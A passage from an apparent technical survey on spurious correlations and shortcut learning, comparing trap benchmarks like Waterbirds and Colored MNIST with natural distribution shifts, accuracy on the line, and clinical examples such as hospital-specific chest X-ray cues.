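In studies of overconfidence, for example, people answer questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and say how sure they are. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right only about 80% of the time. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued that the way experimenters choose the questions affects this result. Suppose somebody knows only which cities have very busy airports, and this cue picks the larger city in 60% of comparisons among the 50 largest American cities. If that person reports 60% confidence, they are exactly right for randomly chosen pairs. But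 if the experimenter prefers surprising pairs, on which the cue works only 40% of the time, the same person will look overconfident.

A test full of conflict cases can have the same effect on a network. In Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour beats one that follows shape for as long as colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. That agreement is 85% in the pooled training data and 10% in the usual test. If a share $r$ of the inputs in actual use came from such a reversed environment and the rest resembled the training data, the colour model's accuracy would be

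$$0.85(1-r)+0.10\,r = 0.85-0.75\,r,$$

which is above 0.75 until $r$ exceeds about 13%. Average accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, though. If all the reversed inputs came from one hospital, that hospital would have a model that is wrong nine times out of ten.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about medicine. If a model will only ever run in large American hospitals, and practice there doesn't change over time, ordinary training could do well by relying on correlations that hold across those hospitals, and a mitigation method could make the model worse. If the model might run anywhere in the world, giving up some accuracy in America could be worthwhile. Whether relying on a cue is harmless or dangerous therefore depends on where the model will be used, which a trap benchmark can't show.

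### How traps differ from natural data

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measured how the correlations in popular benchmarks compare with those in natural datasets. They calculate two quantities. The magnitude of a cue value $a$, such as "water background", is how far it shifts the distribution of the label $y$:

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid s=a)\big).$$

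Here $s$ is the cue, and KL measures the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the cue value carries no information about the label. The prevalence is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold.

With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 100% in the existing benchmarks, 8% in COCO and 15% in COMPAS. COCO is a collection of web photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. COMPAS is a set of predictions about which convicted criminals will reoffend, and the cue is race. Magnitudes were also much lower in natural data.

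A rare cue is a weak basis for a shortcut, even if it is very reliable when present. Suppose half of all pictures belong to the positive class, a logo appears in 10% of pictures, and 98% of the pictures with the logo are positive. Among the pictures without it, 44.7% are positive, so the logo's absence is almost no help in predicting the class. A model that used only the logo would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that used only the background on Waterbirds. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore has to learn something besides the logo to do well. Only 0.2% of the pictures are conflict cases, which have the logo but are negative, and the 90% without the logo neither support the shortcut nor contradict it. Waterbirds has no such neutral pictures, because every bird has a background that predicts its class.

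Kuang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, where the cue is the background colour. In the "weak" version, each colour appears with its own digit half of the time. In the "rare" version, only one of the ten colours predicts a digit, and it appears with that digit 98% of the time. In the "strong" version, all ten colours appear with their own digits 98% of the time. The table shows accuracy on balanced test data.

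| Training | No cue | Weak cue | Rare cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 91.7% | 89.8% | 53.4% |
| LfF | 70.2% | 69.7% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| DisEnt | 75.2% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 84.1% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 67.6% |
| DisEnt with BiasEnsemble | 80.7% | 81.0% | 80.2% | 68.5% |

All four mitigation methods beat ordinary training by at least 11 points when the cue was strong, but did worse than it by at least 7 points in every other column. Testing them only on the strong cue would show an advantage that disappears on data more like COCO.

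The reason is that the methods treat whatever is easy to learn as a shortcut. LfF ("learning from failure") trains one network to pick up easy patterns, and trains a second with more weight on the examples the first does poorly on. The first network learns a strong cue if nearly every picture contains it, but learns the digits if most pictures don't. The second network's training then puts little weight on the ordinary pictures it needs most. The small-network method of Dagaev and colleagues had a similar weakness on pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart.

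Kuang and colleagues propose shuffling patches of each picture while training the first network, so that it can't learn shapes. This raised LfF's accuracy to 91.1% with the weak cue and 89.1% with the rare one, about level with ordinary training. With the rare cue, it also raised LfF's accuracy on conflict cases from 58.0% to 90.6%, above ordinary training's 85.2%. Using this fix requires knowing that the intended feature is shape.

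Despite these measurements, natural data can contain strong shortcuts. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrities' faces, the link between heavy makeup and gender has the same pattern as the planted correlations. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 73.1%, although average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 80.5%. On MNLI, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%.

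Kuang and colleagues also measured one labelled cue at a time, and natural data may contain many more that nobody has labelled. Even if each cue is weak, together they can predict the label well. If 21 independent cues each agree with a two-class label 60% of the time, their majority vote is correct about 83% of the time. A model could then rely heavily on shortcuts even though no single cue has a high magnitude. A trap with one strong cue represents this case poorly, because removing any one of the 21 weak cues would hardly affect the model.

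The designer of a trap knows what the cue is, but in natural data group labels are typically unknown, as Fazla and Hashemi (2026) note in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They add that many existing scores for selecting informative training examples depend largely on the spurious features themselves.

Pretraining can distort the comparison too. Kuang and colleagues trained their image networks from random starting weights, while Sagawa and colleagues started with a network already trained on other photographs. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what a waterbird looks like from about 1,100 examples, so it probably relies more on the background. Its failure may be weak evidence about how a pretrained model would behave. Pretraining can also introduce new cues, such as the watermarks on carton images in the web data used to train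 some versions of CLIP.

### A clinical test with weak and extreme correlations

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven other methods, including IRM and GroupDRO, on two kinds of medical data. The first was records from 30,680 intensive-care patients, which the models used to predict who would die in hospital. The second was chest X-rays from four collections, with a Spanish collection used for testing.

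The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the unmodified X-rays, with eight diagnoses to predict, ordinary training scored 0.862, and no other method beat it when the researchers selected models on the training hospitals. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ordinary training 0.718, but ordinary training varied by 0.053 between runs. A model trained on the test hospital's own data scored 0.841, and Zhang and colleagues point out that many hospitals could train a model on their own data.

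They then planted a shortcut in the intensive-care records by adding a copy of the correct answer with some entries flipped. In the test region, 90% of the copy's entries were wrong. The table shows the results as the copy became less reliable in training. "Best other" is the highest score among the seven methods, which slightly overstates their performance because the highest of seven noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

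| Average share of wrong entries in training | Ordinary, selected on training regions | Best other, same selection | Ordinary, selected on a separate region | Best other, same selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

The only large gain with selection on the training regions came when the planted copy was right 90% of the time in training and wrong 90% of the time at test. The winning method still scored 0.400, which is worse than guessing. A model trained without the planted copy scored about 0.87.

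The data used to select models mattered more than the training method. In the separate region, half of the copy's entries were wrong, so the copy was useless there. Selecting models on that region raised ordinary training's score from 0.305 to 0.678, about four times the gain from the best method under the original selection rule. A hospital would probably benefit more from a little data from somewhere unlike its training sites than from a new algorithm.

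In another experiment, the researchers created a correlation by discarding patients instead of adding a feature. They made death or pneumonia much more common in one gender in the training data, then changed the pattern in the test data. No method consistently beat ordinary training. This setup is closer to how skewed data arise in practice, since a hospital may see more sick men than sick women, but the shift is still artificial.

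Zhang and colleagues suggest that their planted correlations were easier to avoid than natural ones because each was simple, strong and often confined to a single variable. They could also make the training regions differ as much as they liked. When the cue was noise added to patients' weight, larger differences between regions improved both ordinary training and most of the other methods. Nobody knows how many hospitals would provide enough variety to expose the unreliable cues in real data.

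### Whether benchmarks agree with each other

If different benchmarks all measured resistance to shortcuts, we would expect them to rank methods in roughly the same order. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using scores already published with SubpopBench, a library for comparing mitigation methods. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in contexts such as grass and dim light. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

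Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training has to do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Without such a gap, there is nothing for a mitigation method to fix.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods have to get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark has to agree more with benchmarks that measure something similar than with those that don't.

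The last requirement needs a measure of similarity, so Bell and colleagues introduce a statistic $K$ for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train the same model twice, once in the ordinary way and once giving each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would then count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. They compare how well the two models predict the correct answers for the worst test group:

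$$K=\log\frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of that group, $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the reweighted model, and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is the ordinary one. If $K$ is high, discouraging the shortcut makes the worst group much easier to predict. If $K$ is near zero, discouraging it makes little difference, so something other than the shortcut makes the group hard to predict.

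The correlation between cue and label doesn't show whether a model can use the cue. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, for example, their recorded labels "land" and "water" would still correlate with the birds, but no model could use the backgrounds. $K$ changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or obscured the birds with noise, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

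They ran 22 methods on the benchmarks below, two of which were their own. One, Citybirds, copies Waterbirds but uses urban and rural scenes. The other asks a model to tell animals from plants, with a cue (Asia or Europe) that is too hard to extract. The third column shows how much accuracy varies across groups under ordinary training, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Requirements failed |
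|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | None |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | None |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | None |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | None |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | None |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | None |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | Convergent validity |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | None |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | All three |
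| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | Convergent validity |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | None |

The $K$ values help explain why results on Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree. The background is a major reason the worst group in Waterbirds is hard, but in NICO++, discouraging a model from using the labelled cue makes the worst group harder to predict. A method that suppresses one cue well should therefore do well on Waterbirds but offers little benefit on NICO++.

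Some of the verdicts are less secure. ImageNetBG uses natural photographs in nine broad classes, and the version that Bell and colleagues tested has no background labels, so its groups are just the classes. With those labels, it might satisfy the requirements. The verdict on MNLI is also doubtful, because the list includes only one other text benchmark. The comparison must therefore have relied mostly on image benchmarks, whose $K$ values come from a different model, and Bell and colleagues say that $K$ values from different models aren't comparable.

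Requiring ordinary training (ERM) to fail on a benchmark makes sense for comparing mitigation methods, but it excludes datasets on which ordinary training works equally well for every group. People who look only at the remaining benchmarks will overestimate how often ordinary training fails.

### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that users calculate $K$ for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and adopt the best method on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as a user's new problem, and compared it with two alternatives. One was to choose the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was always GroupDRO. The other was to choose the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was always ReSample, a method that balances the groups by sampling.

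The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the chosen method. Dollar Street is a set of photographs of household objects from different parts of the world.

| New problem | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on the nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
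| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark gave the best choice on five of the eight problems, counting a tie on NICO++. But three of the four outright wins were by less than half a point, and on MetaShift this strategy lost by 7.7 points. Its average over all eight problems was 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for the best method on valid benchmarks and 71.5% for the best on all of them. So the test gives only weak support for choosing by similarity. It also shows that rankings can change, since last-layer retraining led the earlier published scores on Waterbirds but LISA led in these new runs (87.0%).

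$K$ also requires group labels for the user's data, and wrong labels make it less accurate. A user with good labels could compare the methods directly on their own data, although that would take far more than the two training runs that $K$ needs. Because $K$ depends on the model, a user who switches to a different pretrained network would have to recalculate it.

### What unrepresentative traps are still good for

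Much of the evidence against trap benchmarks comes from experiments that use them. Kuang and colleagues found the weakness in LfF by changing how common a planted colour was, and Bell and colleagues checked $K$ by adding noise to Waterbirds. In natural data, a cue's strength, its prevalence and the difficulty of the task vary together, so nobody could have changed one and held the others fixed. Changing a single property in a trap permits a causal conclusion about that property, at least for the models and data tested.

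Researchers also plant cues when they have no other way to know the right answer. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) describes software that alters chest X-rays to show what a classifier relies on. To test it, the researchers needed X-rays with a known misleading cue, so they added a black dot to 90% of the images from sick patients. A good result on this test shows only that the software can handle a dot like that one.

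A trap benchmark hardly needs to be representative to show that a failure is possible, as CoinRun did. To estimate how often such failures happen, researchers would need to sample tasks roughly as Brunswik sampled moments in a student's day.

Traps can also test the worst case, within limits. If a trained model has a worst-group accuracy of 60% and only the frequency of each group changes in use, its overall accuracy can't fall below 60%, because an average can't be lower than its lowest component. That guarantee applies only to the trained model, not to the training method when someone uses it on different data, even data with a milder shortcut. LfF got 65.6% of conflict cases right after training with the strong cue, but only 58.0% after training with the rare one.

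Researchers who want to recommend a method for a particular use could combine planted cues with natural conditions. Brunswik accepted such hybrids. In one study of how people judge faces, he and a colleague used a factorial design but left out the unrealistic faces. A hospital could start with its own X-rays and the pretrained network it plans to use, then plant a mark as common and as predictive as the hospital tags it has already found, without telling whoever applies the method what the mark is. It could then make the mark stronger, rarer or less reliable until the ranking of methods changed. This would show how wrong the hospital could be about its own data before it chose the wrong method, but it would not reveal a cue that appears only after a new scanner arrives.

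## Whether natural benchmarks test for shortcuts

Researchers who distrust planted cues could instead test models on natural changes in data, such as photographs from new cameras or X-rays from another hospital. Robustness to artificial changes has been a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. On many natural shifts, the models with the best held-out accuracy also do best on the shifted data, so harmful shortcuts seem to be rare outside the laboratory.

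### Artificial and natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if somebody modified existing images to test robustness, for instance by adding noise, blur or adversarial perturbations, and natural if it uses only unmodified images. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had collected by following the original ImageNet procedure.

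Comparing accuracy on the shifted test alone can mislead. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big),$$

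where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually reach.

Several specially trained models had high effective robustness to corrupted images, but this hardly predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of 0.24). Robustness to adversarial attacks didn't predict it either (−0.05). Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

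This is a reason to distrust artificial tests in general, but it is weaker evidence about trap tasks than it seems. Waterbirds is synthetic by the same definition, since its designers pasted the birds onto new scenes. But adding noise or blur changes how an image looks, whereas a trap changes how a cue relates to the label. Also, none of the 204 models was trained with distributionally robust optimization, the family of methods that includes GroupDRO, because Taori and colleagues knew of no such model already trained on ImageNet. So they did not test whether methods that succeed on traps also help on natural data.

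### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line. The line explained at least 97% of the variation in eight of the ten main comparisons they list, including one that tested models on satellite images from later years. Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same trend as deep networks.

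The line is straight only after a rescaling called the probit transform. It converts an accuracy into the point $z$ on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1. Suppose a shift lowers every model's rescaled accuracy by 0.5:

| Held-out accuracy | Rescaled | After the shift | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 69.1% |
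| 90.0% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78.3% |
| 95.0% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87.4% |
| 97.7% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 93.3% |

Every model loses accuracy on the shifted data, but their ranking stays the same. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) points out that someone choosing a model for this data can therefore take the one with the highest held-out accuracy. It also gives a way to check for the line without labels on the shifted data, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer.

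This looks like good evidence against harmful shortcuts. A harmful shortcut raises held-out accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy, so if models often differed in how much they relied on one, their points would not form a tight rising line.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, so differences in random seed alone did not explain it.

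### Shortcuts in hospital data

The pneumonia detector did badly at new hospitals because it relied on recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. This is a natural case of a shortcut doing harm, since nobody planted the cue. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks trained at some hospitals worked at others.

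Recognizing the hospital can be worth a lot on a held-out test. Suppose two hospitals contribute equally many X-rays, and 30% of patients at one have pneumonia but only 1% at the other. A classifier that recognizes the hospital and knows nothing about lungs can rank every patient from the first hospital above every patient from the second. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is

$$\frac{30}{31}\cdot\frac{99}{169}+\frac12\left(\frac{30}{31}\cdot\frac{70}{169}+\frac{1}{31}\cdot\frac{99}{169}\right)\approx 0.78.$$

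At a third hospital, where every X-ray carries the same signs, the model scores 0.5. A test there would reveal the problem through a natural shift in the data, just as a deliberately built trap would, but a held-out test that mixes patients from the first two hospitals would not reveal it.

Testing a model at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut, though. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset for detecting collapsed lungs in which many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model that relies on the tubes could miss the undiagnosed patients it should find. If doctors at the new hospital also treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, the cue will work there too, and the model may pass the test.

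### When a shift makes a shortcut costly

A shifted test can detect harmful reliance on a cue only if the cue becomes unreliable enough. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a benchmark well specified if the best rule using all the training cues does worse on the shifted test than the best rule using only the stable ones, and misspecified otherwise. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on unstable cues, and report that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. One such condition, given in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the unstable cue's relation to the label reverses or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

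We can work out what "weak enough" means in a simple case. Suppose a model receives two measurements of each patient. One is a stable sign of disease and the other is an unstable cue. In training, each measurement averages $+1$ for sick patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and half of the patients are sick. The most accurate rule adds the two measurements and answers "sick" if the sum is positive. On the shifted test, the cue averages $+c$ for sick patients and $-c$ for healthy ones. The rule's accuracy is then

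$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+c}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The stable sign alone has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, on both tests.

| Strength of the cue at test, $c$ | Accuracy of the cue alone | Accuracy of the rule using both | Accuracy of the stable sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 75.8% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
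| 0.414 | 66.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

When the cue's accuracy falls from 84.1% to 75.8%, a model still gains by using it. The benchmark becomes well specified only when the cue's accuracy falls below about 66%. Above that point, the rule that is more accurate on held-out data is also more accurate on shifted data, as in accuracy on the line. Below it, the order reverses. In the usual Colored MNIST test, colour is far below the equivalent point, with 10% accuracy compared with 75% for shape.

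Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI, these included datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection with shifts such as new hospitals or camera locations. Most datasets showed accuracy on the line, so they concluded that these datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts.

If that is correct, there is another possible explanation for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that well-tuned ordinary training did about as well as the best mitigation methods. Ordinary training uses whatever predicts the label, which works well on a misspecified benchmark. A method that discards unstable cues has nothing to gain there and may lose accuracy.

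The audit recommends looking for natural interventions, events that change a correlation without anybody designing the change. Salaudeen and colleagues give a pandemic as an example. A hospital whose pneumonia patients had mostly been elderly might suddenly admit many younger ones, which would expose a classifier that relied on signs of age. Such an event can supply many conflict cases while leaving the images natural. Researchers still have to check that the event weakened the cue enough and didn't also change the disease they want to detect.

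### The choice of models and the quality of labels

Whether a benchmark shows accuracy on the line also depends on the models. Suppose each model follows a cue on a random share of images and the intended feature on the rest. The cue predicts the correct label for 95% of held-out images and 50% of shifted ones, while each model's accuracy when it follows the intended feature is the same on both sets.

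| Model | Share of images on which it follows the cue | Accuracy when using the intended feature | Held-out accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 75% | 66% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 83% | 74% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| D | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| E | 50% | 85% | 90% | 67.5% |
| F | 100% | 85% | 95% | 50% |

A researcher who tested only models A, B and C would find that shifted accuracy rises in a perfect line with held-out accuracy, even though the cue harms all three. Model C would score 90% on the shifted test instead of 82% if it ignored the cue. The three models fall on a rising line because they rely on the cue equally and differ only in how well they use the intended feature. Models D, E and F differ only in how much they rely on the cue, and their shifted accuracy falls as their held-out accuracy rises. Across all six models, the correlation is weak,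 at about −0.26.

So accuracy on the line can't show that models avoid a harmful cue, or that a benchmark is misspecified, unless the models differ enough in how much they use the cue. Researchers can easily end up with models that are too similar, because models from ordinary training on the same data may all have learned much the same shortcut. Keeping only the models with at least 90% held-out accuracy would also discard D, the best of the six on the shifted test.

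Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance can be inversely correlated on natural data. When they tested a more diverse set of models than earlier studies had, some real datasets no longer showed a strong positive correlation. They suggest that flawed experimental design may be one reason why earlier researchers almost never saw inverse correlations. People had explained this rarity by saying that real benchmarks contain only mild shifts. However, a set of very unusual models could also produce an inverse correlation that would never matter to someone choosing among ordinary models.

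The label-free check has a similar weakness. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that a spurious correlation bends the line into a moon shape, and that agreement between models then follows a higher curve than accuracy does. Estimates of shifted accuracy based on agreement would therefore tend to be too high when a shortcut is present.

Wrong training labels can also reverse the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST and tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Without label noise in training, models with better held-out accuracy did better on the shifted test. They did worse on it when the training labels were noisy and the networks had fitted every one. The positive relation returned when the researchers stopped training before the networks had fitted the wrong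 labels. The researchers also found the inverse relation on satellite photographs.

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use something other than the intended feature, which may cause errors on new data. Studies that use carefully labelled datasets could therefore find accuracy on the line more often than people with messier data would.

### Shifted tests that hide a reversal

Across models, accuracy on a whole shifted test can have a strong positive correlation with held-out accuracy even when the correlation is negative on a large part of that test. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method, OODSelect, to find such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used an optimizer to search for a subset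 of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with held-out accuracy.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest reported subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower, which by convention is not considered weak. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their scores, so a few unusual models affect it less. VLCS, Terra Incognita and PACS are the DomainBed datasets described earlier.

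| Shifted test | Correlation on all examples | Largest subset with a reversed relation | Share of the test | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
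| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using ranks does not change their conclusions. That holds for most of these subsets, but not for PACS or hospital 5 in Camelyon17, where the rank correlation is positive. A few unusual models may have caused the negative correlations in those two. The chest X-rays are the only dataset where the reported subset covers more than half of the test.

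One objection is that the researchers chose these examples because the relation reversed on them. Suppose one model has better held-out accuracy than another and also gets more of 100 shifted images right, 75 to 70. It gets 12 images right that the other gets wrong, and misses 7 that the other gets right. If we remove those 12, the first model gets 63 of the remaining 88 right and the other gets 70. We could do this with any two models, as long as the better one misses at least one image that the other gets right, so the reversal would not be evidence about shortcuts.

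The trick is much harder to repeat on models that played no part in choosing the images. The researchers therefore chose the examples using 60% of the models, picked the best settings using another 20%, and calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%. The reversal still appeared, so different models must gain and lose on many of the same examples. It also appeared on the chest X-rays when they chose examples using some architecture families and tested on others, although its strength changed. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Subsets chosen separately at different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance.

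These checks make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that a shortcut is the cause. Wrong labels in the test could also reverse the relation, because a better model gives the true answer more often and so disagrees with a wrong label more often. To test whether general difficulty or label noise could explain the reversal, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the examples that models most often got wrong, and found correlations near zero. This is weaker evidence against those explanations than it seems, because if no model gets any of the chosen examples right, every model has the same score and there can be no correlation. In the larger sets of hard chest X-rays, where scores can vary, the correlation fell as low as −0.44.

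Another result is evidence against the wrong-label explanation. The researchers also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. The models with better accuracy on the original data also did better on the selected examples, with a correlation of 0.94 for the chest X-rays. If wrong labels were causing the reversal, we might expect to see it in these models too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that vision-language models resist shortcuts, because the models may have seen both sets of images in training, or neither.

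Information about the patients gives some idea of what the selected chest X-rays have in common. The category "Pleural Other", which covers conditions of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full test. The share of patients with support devices also differed significantly, which is consistent with the chest-tube example but does not prove that tubes are the cue. The share of X-rays with no finding was almost the same in both, at 39% and 38%, so the selection did not simply pick out one of the two answers.

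Attempts to describe the subsets automatically worked less well. One description of the images selected from VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", even though the dataset consists of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Without a good description, a hospital using the method would have a list of old images on which better models did worse, but no way to tell whether a new patient's X-ray belongs with them.

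### How common harmful shortcuts are

If only average accuracy on the shifted data matters, a defender of natural benchmarks can reasonably say that a correlation isn't spurious as long as it still helps on average. This defense doesn't work for the collapsed-lung classifier. If 80% of the positive images show a tube, a model that looks only for tubes will detect 80% of the cases but no untreated patients. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about associations between gender and occupation. If such an association holds in both the training data and the test data, a model that relies on it will appear to generalize well but give worse results for people who don't fit it.

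But their evidence doesn't measure how often harmful shortcuts occur. OODSelect searches for reversals, and the largest subset it finds can include many examples on which no shortcut misled a model. In the example with two models, the reversed subset contained 88 of the 100 images, but the better model did worse on only 7 of them. The 77% for chest X-rays could likewise include many images on which better models did neither better nor worse.

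Choosing only well-specified benchmarks creates a similar problem, as does Bell and colleagues' requirement that ordinary training fail. If relying on unstable cues lowers accuracy in 10 of 100 natural shifts and researchers keep only those 10 as benchmarks, every benchmark will show harm. They would have to count across all 100 to learn that harm occurs in only 10% of shifts.

The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues is closer to such a count, because it includes the benchmarks that failed. It found that most popular datasets show accuracy on the line, which is some evidence that harmful shifts are a minority among them, at least for average accuracy and the models tested. But researchers did not choose these datasets at random from real uses of machine learning, so a hospital has no particular reason to expect the shift from a new scanner to resemble the shifts in the PACS dataset.

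A more direct approach is to measure a model's reliance on known shortcuts and check whether its score on a natural shifted test reflects that reliance. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) does this for question answering, comparing scores on shifted datasets with failures that earlier researchers had documented. The approach requires that someone has already identified the shortcuts, usually with conflict cases like those in HANS or by planting a cue themselves.
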